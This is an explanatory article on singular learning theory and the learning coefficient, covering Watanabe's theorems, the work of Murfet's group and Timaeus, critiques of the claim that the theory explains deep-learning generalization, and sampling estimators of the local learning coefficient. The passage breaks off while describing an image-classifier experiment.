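# Daniel Murfet's group, Timaeus and the claim that singular learning theory explains deep learning

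## What is singular learning theory, and who applied it to neural networks?

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed since the early 2000s. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Around 2020 Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and his colleagues began to argue that the theory could help explain why very large networks work as well as they do. In 2023 a new nonprofit, Timaeus, took up the same research to improve AI safety.

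Watanabe's theorems bear on whether a model with an enormous number of parameters can generalize, which means predict new data well. People often confuse this with whether networks trained in practice generalize for the reason the theory gives, which only experiments can settle.

### The puzzle

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network fits the data. Plotting the loss as a height above every possible parameter setting gives a surface called the loss landscape, and training moves downhill on it.

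Classical learning theory explains generalization by the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how many patterns the class could fit, including meaningless ones. If the capacity is small, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be luck. In *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2022), Wei, Murfet and colleagues review why this explanation fails for deep networks. A large network can fit training images that have been labeled at random, even though those labels contain no pattern that applies to new images. A network of the same design trained on the correct labels predicts new images well. The capacity is very large and the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only one network generalizes. Guarantees based on capacity alone are usually too weak to rule anything out.

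Rules for choosing between models have the same problem. The standard Bayesian information criterion adds a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters and n data points. When d is in the millions, the penalty is so large that anyone following the criterion would almost never choose a deep network. Wei and colleagues call this argument a serious mathematical error, because the derivation of the criterion holds only for regular models.

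### Regular and singular models

Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the data, giving a posterior distribution rather than a single best setting. Each setting's posterior weight is its prior weight times a factor that shrinks exponentially with its total loss on the data. In the theory, the height of the loss landscape is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's prediction, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The simplest version of the theory also assumes realizability, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly.

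A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the parameters move, so if it is invertible, a small step in any direction changes the distribution at first order. Linear regression is the usual example of a regular model. Its loss surface is a bowl with one lowest point, and as data accumulate, the posterior settles into a narrowing bell curve around that point.

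Even a network with one neuron breaks them. Suppose the neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and multiplies that by an output weight v. With w = 2 and v = 3, an input of 1 gives 6. With w = 6 and v = 1 it also gives 6, and the two settings give the same output for every other input too, because multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by the same number doesn't change the output. The equivalent settings form a curve. Wei and colleagues show that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is not invertible at any nontrivial setting of the weights.

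If the scaling symmetry were the only obstacle to using classical statistics, one could remove it by fixing the scale of each neuron. Murfet conceded to Daniel Filan, in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, that this symmetry on its own is a "boring technical thing". He is interested in degeneracy, the freedom to change parameters near a solution while hardly changing the loss, because its amount and kind vary between solutions.

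The same neuron gives a small example. Suppose the correct output is always zero. The neuron is then correct whenever w or v is zero, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross. From most points on these lines, you can move in only one direction, back or forth along the line, and keep the output at zero. Where they cross, you can move along either line, but changing both w and v makes the output nonzero. Neither a bowl nor a smooth valley has this shape. Mathematicians call the crossing point a singularity.

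### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Watanabe's theory needs a number for how degenerate a solution is, and the clearest way to define it is by volume. Choose a tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and under natural conditions it follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). In some cases a logarithmic factor multiplies the right-hand side, but the exponent stays the same. A small λ means that the volume near the solution shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so it stays relatively large even at a strict tolerance.

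Volume matters because the posterior weight of a parameter setting falls exponentially with its loss. After n data points, a setting whose loss is ε above the minimum has roughly e^(−nε) times the weight of a setting at the minimum. Most of the weight therefore lies on settings whose loss is within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum, and a region's share depends on the volume of such settings it contains.

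Two loss functions of two parameters show how much the exponents can differ. Each reaches its minimum of zero at the origin, and each parameter ranges from −1 to 1.

For the loss w1² + w2², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1, and halving ε halves the area.

For the loss w1²w2⁴, consider the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. The loss is below ε when w1 times w2² is below √ε. If w2 is less than ε^(1/4), every value of w1 qualifies, which gives a strip of area ε^(1/4). For larger w2, w1 must be below √ε/w2², and integrating over this region adds ε^(1/4) − √ε. The total is 2ε^(1/4) − √ε. As ε shrinks, the ε^(1/4) term dominates, so λ = 1/4, and halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−1/4), about 0.84.

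| Tolerance ε | Share of the square with w1² + w2² < ε | Share with w1²w2⁴ < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 53% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 19% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 6.2% |

The second loss arises naturally, up to a constant, when a model predicts w1·w2²·x and the true answer is zero plus Gaussian noise.

λ can be found by counting parameters when the loss near a solution is a sum of squares in some of them and does not depend on the others. It is then half the number of parameters that affect the loss. In the example Murfet gave Filan, there are ten parameters and the loss is a sum of eight squares, so λ is 8/2 = 4. In a regular model all d parameters matter, so λ = d/2. For this reason people read 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

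Two ways of counting effective parameters fail for the loss w1²w2⁴. The first uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature and is the usual test for flat directions. At the origin every entry is zero, which implies no effective parameters. Liam Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, calls that kind of answer ridiculous, since zero effective parameters ought to mean that the loss is zero everywhere. The second method counts the dimensions of the set of perfect solutions. This set consists of the two axes, which are one-dimensional, and that leaves one effective parameter and λ = 1/2. But near the line w2 = 0 the loss rises with the fourth power of w2, more gently than any square, so more of the nearby points have low loss than this count assumes. The correct value of 2λ is one half, so the effective number of parameters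 need not be a whole number.

Another weakness of curvature bears on the deep learning folklore that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. Making the bowl a hundred times steeper, 100w1² + 100w2², reduces the area to πε/100, which changes the constant c but leaves the exponent λ at 1. Comparing constants makes sense in regular models, where all minima share the same exponent. In singular models the exponents differ, and at a small enough tolerance a difference in exponent outweighs any difference in constant. Wei and colleagues show that one popular flatness measure, which compares the volume near a minimum with ε^(d/2), is not a fixed property of the minimum in the singular case, because its value depends on the choice of ε.

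For a loss of the form w1^(2a)·w2^(2b), with a and b positive, λ is the smaller of 1/(2a) and 1/(2b). Watanabe's central idea was to convert every other loss into this form using Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities. The theorem guarantees new coordinates in which the loss near a singularity is a product of powers, up to a factor that doesn't affect λ. The change of coordinates distorts volume, so the calculation has to correct for that.

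For example, substituting w1 = u and w2 = uv in the plain bowl turns the loss into u²(1 + v²), which is essentially u². A small patch of area du dv in the new coordinates has area |u| du dv in the old ones. Integrating |u| from zero to √ε gives a result proportional to ε, so λ = 1, as before.

The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Carroll thinks the theorem can likely be extended to other losses. Nobody can carry out the resolution by hand for a real network, and the group later turned to estimating λ by sampling.

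### From Watanabe to Resolution

Watanabe set out the theory in two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). For a long time few others worked on it. Murfet told Filan that, as far as he knew, only Watanabe and his collaborators had really studied how the posterior of a singular model changes as data accumulate. Murfet's own group had been working on it for three or four years by then.

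The statistician Wei, Murfet and four other members of Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics wrote the group's first paper on the subject. They posted a first version in 2020 and published it in an IEEE journal in 2022. They called it an invitation because few deep learning researchers had taken up the theory, although neural networks had been known to be singular for about twenty years. They combined Watanabe's results with small experiments and argued that λ is the right way to count a network's effective parameters. Carroll, who wrote a 2021 thesis on phase transitions in neural networks, later explained the theory to a wider audience in a series of online posts.

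By the summer of 2023, singular learning theory had attracted people working on AI safety, and a conference in Berkeley brought together people from the two fields. Timaeus announced its founding that October. Its core team was Jesse Hoogland as executive director, Stan van Wingerden for operations and finances, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for strategy and outreach. Hoogland and van Wingerden had degrees in theoretical physics, and Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student with a background in mathematics. They started with a $142,000 grant. Murfet, who had established the research agenda, kept his university post, though one version of Timaeus's announcement lists him as research director. Wei was among the collaborators.

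In an update four months later, Timaeus said it had started out unsure whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities in networks of a realistic size, and whether the theory's predictions held in those networks.

Murfet gave up a tenured position and left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile page at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

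In June 2026 he and several colleagues helped start a much larger nonprofit. Its founding team included four people from Timaeus (Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi) and three from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of its alignment team). They launched it as Sequent but renamed it Resolution two weeks later because, Irving explained, a former colleague of his had just founded a company called Sequent. The new name refers both to a method of automated proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities.

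Singular learning theory is one of several research areas at Resolution, along with game theory and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. The founders do not expect the theory to be enough alone. In their launch post, they write that it might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

The funding is much larger than in 2023. In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder. Of this, $108 million is a base sum and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes it as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever.

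Timaeus has probably merged into Resolution. In April 2026 it was still recruiting under its own name, and new staff were to report to Murfet and van Wingerden. Both then joined Resolution's founding team, along with Hoogland and other Timaeus researchers. *Resolution*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, describes Resolution as "renamed from Timaeus in October 2026". That does not fit Irving's account of the name, unless it refers to the organization's legal entity. The page is weak evidence for a formal merger.

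## What does the theory say about generalization, and what does it leave unexplained?

Watanabe proved two results that connect the learning coefficient λ to how well a model learns, and Wei and colleagues built their case for applying the theory to deep learning on them:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

average generalization error ≈ λ/n

Here n is the number of data points and L is the average loss per data point at the best parameter setting. The free energy of a region of parameters is minus the logarithm of its unnormalized posterior weight. The generalization error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's prediction. The prediction must be Bayesian, meaning that it averages the outputs of all parameter settings in proportion to their posterior weight.

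### Where the formulas come from

The free energy formula follows from the volume law, V(ε) ≈ cε^λ, and the fact that posterior weight falls exponentially as loss rises. Integrating e^(−nε) times cλε^(λ−1) over ε gives the total weight, which is a constant times n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that is λ log n plus a constant. The term nL accounts for how well the best setting fits the data.

The error formula comes from the rise in free energy when one more data point is added. This rise equals the Bayesian model's loss in predicting that point. Part of the loss is randomness that no model could predict, and the rest, on average, is the generalization error. The λ log n term rises by λ log(n+1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n. A full proof takes more care because the free energy formula omits smaller terms.

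In a regular model λ = d/2, and the free energy formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Using d/2 for a singular model penalizes it for redundant parameters. The model from the previous section, which predicts w1·w2²·x when the true answer is zero plus noise, has two parameters but λ = 1/4. With 1,000 data points, the BIC penalty is log 1,000, about 6.9, while the correct penalty is about 1.7. The BIC therefore understates the probability that the model gives to the data by a factor of about 180. Using d/2 also makes the predicted generalization error four times too high. For a network with millions of parameters, the excess penalty could be enormous, depending on λ. In general, the theory guarantees only that λ is at most d/2 when the model can reproduce the true distribution.

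The formulas also distinguish Bayesian prediction from the usual practice of keeping a single parameter setting. The error of the single best-fitting setting shrinks like C/n. C equals λ in regular models, so with enough data the two methods do equally well there, but C is generally larger than λ in singular models.

### Two small experiments

Nobody can compute the full Bayesian average for a sizeable network, so Wei and colleagues tried an approximation that takes less computation. They used a small, randomly drawn network as the true model, generated data from it and trained a network of the same design on that data. They then froze the early layers, sampled the weights of the last one or two layers from their posterior, and averaged the predictions.

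They compared this with a point estimate, which uses the single setting with the highest posterior weight, and with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve, as if the model were regular. They averaged the error over 30 training sets of each size and plotted it against 1/n. The slope corresponds to λ or C, and a lower slope is better.

| Early hidden layers | Last two layers | Sampling two layers | Sampling one layer | Point estimate | Laplace, one layer |
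|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 9.71 | 6.41 | 10.71 | 2,155 |
| 5 | Linear | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 2,039 |
| 1 | ReLU | 3.12 | 3.15 | 5.34 | 1,121 |
| 5 | ReLU | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 1,416 |

Sampling did better than the point estimate every time. Sampling one layer often did better than sampling two, which was surprising because sampling two comes closer to the full Bayesian average. Wei and colleagues suspected that the sampler worked poorly on the singular posterior of the two-layer problem. In the fitted slopes, one layer is clearly better only in the first row.

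The Laplace approximation broke down numerically on two layers, as expected. It also failed on one layer, which is harder to interpret. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a linear regression, whose posterior should be close to a bell curve, so singularity is an unlikely cause.

The experiment supports the advantage of averaging in very small networks. It doesn't test whether λ predicts the size of the error, because nobody knew λ for these networks. As far as Wei and colleagues knew in 2022, the only experimental checks of the λ/n formula were on reduced rank regression, which amounts to a two-layer linear network.

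Their other experiment tested whether λ rises with the complexity of the target. They used ReLU networks with five hidden neurons and 21 parameters, 1,000 data points, and targets built from three, four or five neurons. They estimated λ at 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. If the model were regular, λ would be 21/2 = 10.5 for all three (the published version misprints this as 10.75). The estimates rise as predicted, but the first two have standard deviations of about 0.027 and 0.025, which are larger than the differences between successive estimates.

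The values themselves have a bigger problem. Wei and colleagues noted that counting parameters would give λ = 8 for the five-neuron target, and concluded from their far lower estimate that the loss is not quadratic near the solutions. A hand calculation, which is not in their paper, also gives 8. Each neuron that the target needs switches on along its own line in the input space. Its parameters can change the output near that line in three independent ways, and no other neuron can cancel these changes. The network's constant term adds one more independent change. The spare neurons can have parameters that keep them switched off, so that they don't affect the loss. A target with m neurons therefore has λ = (3m + 1)/2, which is 5, 6.5 and 8 for the three targets.

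λ rises with complexity here and stays below 10.5, but the estimates were too low by factors of about 10 to 14. Either the sampler failed to explore the posterior or 1,000 data points were too few.

### What the theorems assume

The standard theorems assume Bayesian learning, a fixed model, a number of data points that grows without limit, realizability, and an analytic loss.

Wei and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes the relation between SGD and the posterior, and the fact that no parameter setting reproduces real-world data exactly. Modified theorems cover some of these "unrealizable" cases under an extra condition called relatively finite variance. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that the loss of a ReLU network is not always analytic. They thought this was probably not a fundamental problem, because networks that use SiLU, a smooth, analytic relative of ReLU, perform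 competitively on standard benchmarks.

Their list did not include the size of the dataset, n. A later survey of the theory, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), concedes that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

The most obvious gap is between SGD and the posterior, since practitioners train with SGD and use the single parameter setting where it stops. Murfet told Filan that the Gibbs generalization error comes closer to what practitioners measure. It is the average error on new data of single settings drawn from the posterior. To connect it with practice, one has to assume that the end points of many SGD runs are distributed roughly like the posterior. Murfet said that nobody had shown this and that he didn't expect a solution soon.

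Murfet did see a reason for hope in deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together with no nonlinearity in between. Started from small weights, they tend to learn a simple, low-rank approximation first and add complexity one rank at a time. The posterior similarly moves through solutions in order of increasing λ as data accumulate. But he called it a big leap to assume that networks in general behave this way. For now, he would use the theory to predict which of two similar solutions has more posterior weight when one is more accurate and the other has a lower λ, then check whether SGD finds that solution.

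### Skalse's polynomial

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that Watanabe's theorems can't explain why neural networks generalize. Of the functions a large network could learn that fit its training data, most predict new data badly, yet training usually produces one that predicts well. The network must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference among functions that fit equally well. This bias comes from the prior and from the map that turns parameters into functions, but the theorems cover good and bad maps alike. Skalse doesn't object to the theory's Bayesian assumption, because he thinks SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling.

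Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four. The five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters, with no parameter shared between them. The training data are a single point, x = 1 and y = 1, which the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. Skalse claimed that x⁴, the complicated solution, has the lowest λ, so the model is "biased towards solutions with high complexity, rather than solutions with low complexity". His conclusion requires the constant term to be the product of five parameters and the coefficient of x⁴ to be a single parameter. He first had these the wrong way round and corrected them after a reader objected.

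Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower λ. The following calculation is new here and comes from neither of them.

If all the data are at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the coefficients. One coefficient is a single parameter, and changing it always changes the sum at the same rate, so the exact fits form a smooth 14-dimensional surface. The loss rises quadratically in the one direction perpendicular to that surface. Every exact fit therefore has λ = 1/2, whichever polynomial it gives.

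If the inputs are spread over an interval, the data determine all five coefficients, and near a solution the loss behaves like the sum of their squared errors. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their contributions to λ add. Each contributes 1/2, whether or not its correct value is zero, so the targets 1 and x⁴ both have λ = 5/2.

The two targets differ only in the logarithmic factor of the volume law, (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity, equal to 7 for the target 1 and 11 for the target x⁴. The larger multiplicity lowers the free energy by an extra 4 log log n, which grows very slowly.

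So Skalse was wrong that λ favours x⁴, but the model does favour it, because logarithmic factors can matter a great deal at ordinary scales. A random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.01 one time in a hundred, while the product of five such numbers does so about half the time. The constant term is such a product, so it is often close to zero, and the model then favours x⁴. The example is also easy to repair so that λ itself favours x⁴. In the model a³ + bx⁴, with inputs spread over an interval, λ is 1 for the target 1 and 2/3 for the target x⁴. Skalse is therefore still right that a function with a low λ need not be one that anyone would call simple.

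Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions. He argued that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, and that Skalse's own example works by changing the map. He is right, but this doesn't answer the criticism. Although one can calculate λ for any given map, the theorems don't show that the maps of neural networks give a low λ on the problems people care about.

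Murfet largely agreed. In his replies to Skalse, he separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all. He thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from the gaps concerning SGD, finite data and realizability. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He said the theory was far from answering this, since it had few results specific to neural networks and nobody could say what makes data natural.

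He also defended λ as a different kind of complexity from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, regardless of the model used to learn it. λ measures how much more precisely one must specify the parameters of a given model to bring a nearly correct solution closer to the truth. He argued that the theory at least reduces the open question to a sharper one. The Gibbs generalization error is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is about the loss at the solution and ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from Watanabe's theory. The question is then why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction was not trivial, but thought that studying the map directly would make more progress.

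One reader suggested filling the gap by supposing that a narrow network generated the data. A wider network would then have spare neurons and therefore more degenerate solutions, which would make the data easier to learn. Skalse answered that this assumes the world resembles small neural networks, which is close to assuming that the bias is good. Both men expected λ to correlate with simplicity in real networks, and Skalse agreed that his polynomial was a pathological case. Murfet also conceded that some introductions had let readers believe the theory had settled the question about neural networks.

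His position seems not to have changed. A comment apparently by Murfet in the 2026 discussion *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* rejects the idea that the theory explains why networks trained by SGD generalize. According to the comment, the theory provides a framework in which very large Bayesian models need not generalize badly. He expects later work to show that posterior probabilities govern SGD to a significant degree.

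### Is there ever enough data?

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked on λ estimates, thinks the theory may fail even for Bayesian learning. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* he points out that the theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while the data grow. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formulas might be accurate only with exponentially more data than anyone will ever have.

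He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding a tiny imperfection to make it w⁴ + 0.000001w² changes λ to 1/2, the regular value. The imperfection matters only once the loss is down to about 10^(−12), so with a billion data points the model would still behave as if λ were 1/4. The theorem's value of 1/2 is therefore right for infinite data but wrong for any dataset in use. One could apply the theory to the idealized loss w⁴ instead, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that the answer is close.

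Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks such idealizations fail. One is a network that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Physicists' mean-field methods predict its free energy from the distribution of weights in each neuron, and no single singularity determines the result. The other is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. In real networks, the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, fall off gradually toward zero, so treating the small ones as exactly zero gives the wrong growth of free energy with n. He left out much of the mathematics and promised a fuller version, so this example is a strong challenge but not yet a worked-out refutation.

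He does value Timaeus's experiments. In his view they measure quantities from statistical physics that remain meaningful whether or not singularities explain them.

In the 2026 discussion of the same dispute, one participant argued that a theory of unlimited data is an odd tool for explaining generalization, which means guessing correctly from few examples. He guessed that networks usually start to generalize before λ log n outweighs the terms the formula drops. Someone, again apparently Murfet, replied that asymptotic formulas often work well outside their strict range and that only experiments can show where. In 2023 Murfet had already reported that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy models, while its use for large language models remained an open question.

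### Rival explanations

Skalse prefers to explain generalization by the map between parameters and functions. If you choose a network's weights at random, simple functions come up exponentially more often than complicated ones. If SGD behaves roughly like picking at random among the weights that fit the data, it will usually find a simple function.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. They trained networks on 64 of the strings until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training strings, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the rest.

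In tanh networks, starting from more widely spread weights weakens the preference for simple functions. Networks with the weaker bias also fitted the training data perfectly, but they did significantly worse on simple targets. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than average, but the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and the weaker bias could not offset that growth. Mingard and colleagues then multiplied the measured bias by how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The result matched the main trends in what SGD found.

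This is better evidence about cause than a correlation, and it supports treating SGD as roughly Bayesian, at least in a very small system. It doesn't explain why the map has this bias. A reader of Skalse's post pointed out that any map with a short description must give complicated functions little weight, including maps for polynomials that generalize badly. We therefore still need to explain what is special about neural networks. The same reader suggested using λ to estimate how much parameter space each function occupies.

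Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that large networks don't need a new theory of generalization. He recommends a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial at every dataset size.

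For the mathematics he relies on PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error on new data, and on a simpler bound from the same family. Give each possible trained model h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n)

If the prior gives more probability to models with short descriptions, log 1/P(h) is roughly the compressed file size in bits times log 2. A model that compresses to a million bits, trained on 100 million independent examples, would have an expected loss at most about 0.06 above its training loss. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, and researchers have obtained informative bounds of this kind for models with billions of parameters.

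The bound doesn't assume realizability or unlimited data, and it applies to a network trained by SGD. But it is only an upper limit, while λ/n is meant to approximate the error itself. The bound also takes the compressed size of the trained network as given. Wilson argues that large networks tend towards compressible solutions, but the bound doesn't explain why training finds them.

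## Can the learning coefficient be measured in real networks, and does it track generalization?

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Murfet's group needed a way to estimate it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023; final version at AISTATS 2025), coauthored by Murfet and Wei, proposed a method based on sampling. The method works well in linear networks, where its estimates can be checked against exact values. In most other networks there is nothing to check them against, and the evidence that they track generalization is correlational.

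### Why measure λ at one solution?

Watanabe's λ describes all the best parameter settings together, and the most degenerate of them determines its value. Training ends at a single setting, w*, which may be less degenerate. Lau and colleagues therefore applied the volume law only to a small ball around w*. They call the resulting exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*). *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that people estimate this local value in practice.

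The extra precision Murfet described in his reply to Skalse is about λ(w*) bits for each halving of an already small tolerance. Smooth, reversible changes of coordinates can change curvature but not the LLC.

The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum of the true loss. A trained network's weights may not be at such a minimum, which causes some of the estimator's failures.

### How the estimator works

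Near w*, the free energy is approximately nL(w*) + λ(w*) log n, where L is now the average loss on the training data. In principle one could compute the free energy, subtract the first term and divide by log n. But that requires an integral over millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate an average instead:

1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Give each nearby setting w a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours low loss. The second pulls samples back towards w* and replaces the hard edge of the ball. The inverse temperature β is 1 in the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β lets samples climb to higher losses. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, because Watanabe proved in 2013 that the average total loss at this temperature matches the free energy to leading order.
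3. Draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters slightly downhill on a random batch of data and slightly towards w*, then adds random noise.
4. Discard the early samples, average the loss of the rest, and compute

estimated LLC = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

This works for the same reason as the free energy formula, with e^(−nβε) in place of e^(−nε). The samples' excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying its average by nβ gives λ.

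Here is an example with invented numbers. A network has 1,000 parameters and 10,000 training examples, so log n is 9.21 and nβ is 1,086. Its loss is 0.500 at w*, and the sampled losses average 0.523. The estimated LLC is 1,086 × 0.023, or about 25, while a regular model of this size would have an LLC of 500. A second network also has a loss of 0.500, but its sampled losses average 0.512, so its estimated LLC is about 13. Random disturbances raise its loss less, so it is more degenerate than the first.

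Lau and colleagues could not prove that the pull towards w* leaves the answer unchanged. They conjecture that it does under suitable conditions on γ. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what can go wrong. In a direction where the loss is a simple bowl with curvature h, the correct contribution to λ is 1/2, however small h is. With the pull, the contribution becomes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

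This is close to 1/2 only when nβh is much larger than γ, so the estimator treats a direction with too little curvature as flat. It therefore measures degeneracy at a scale determined by its settings, whereas the LLC is defined as a limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

### Where the right answer is known

The main test used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but using several makes the loss landscape much more degenerate. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the λ of these networks in 2024. The table applies the formula to networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten units in every layer in between, in the case where the correct output is always zero.

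| Number of matrices | Parameters | Half the parameters | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 33.5 |

Adding layers increases the number of parameters but lowers λ.

Lau and colleagues generated 545 random networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. They used synthetic data that each network could reproduce exactly. Their estimates of the learning coefficient were close to Aoyagi's values at every size. The estimates were just as accurate when they first trained a network with SGD and measured where training stopped. A few runs failed because the sampler diverged.

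The comparison is flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, the lowest value among all the best settings, while Lau and colleagues measured λ at randomly chosen ones. They acknowledged this and expected the difference to be small.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed the flaw by constructing parameter settings whose LLC they could compute exactly. Some settings were as degenerate as possible, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Other settings were more typical, but their exact LLC is so laborious to find that these networks had at most about 10,000 parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared five samplers.

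Every sampler gave the correct average at some step size, but with plain SGLD many runs diverged at those step sizes. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical settings, but its estimates were consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks in the correct order more often. However, their estimates were too high at typical settings.

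Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, it returns absurdly high values or none at all, while plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value. They saw the same difference when they measured parts of a small language model, where the true values are unknown.

They also point out that nobody has explained why this works. The usual proofs that such samplers converge assume that the slope of the loss doesn't grow too fast far from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, which breaks the assumption when N is greater than 1. The basic full-data version of the algorithm provably diverges when the slope grows faster than linearly. Sampling near w* evidently yields useful information before this fast growth becomes a problem.

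### Values for nonlinear networks

Fewer results exist for nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function, assuming realizability. When the correct output is always zero, one finds the bound by adding the exponents of x that appear in the activation function's power series, smallest first, until the sum reaches the number of input weights. The bound on 2λ is the number of exponents added, up to the number of output weights. If only part of the last exponent fits, it counts as a fraction.

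Suppose a network has one input, one output and three hidden neurons that use SiLU, whose series contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Kurumadani's upper bound counts each power once in this case, starting from the lowest, until the powers add up to the number of hidden neurons. The powers 1 and 2 add up to three, so 2λ is at most 2 and λ is at most 1, compared with 3 for half the number of parameters. The bound equals the known exact values for networks with one input, but it can be too high for networks with two or more.

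In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (2026), Graziani studies networks whose activation function is a power. He proves that λ often doesn't fall at singular points of the set of functions that a network can compute. If no parameter setting that produces the function has any degeneracy beyond the network's built-in symmetries, λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters left after removing those symmetries. λ falls below d/2 when some setting has further directions that leave the output unchanged at first order. So a network can be singular and still have a λ close to half its number of parameters.

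### Test accuracy in an image classifier

Lau and colleagues tested whether the LLC tracks generalization by training ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one setting of SGD at a time. They tried five learning rates (the size of each training step) from 0.005 to 0.2, seven batch sizes (the number of images per step) from 16 to 1,024, and ten momentum values (how far each step continues in the direction of earlier ones) from 0 to 0.9, with five random seeds for each value.

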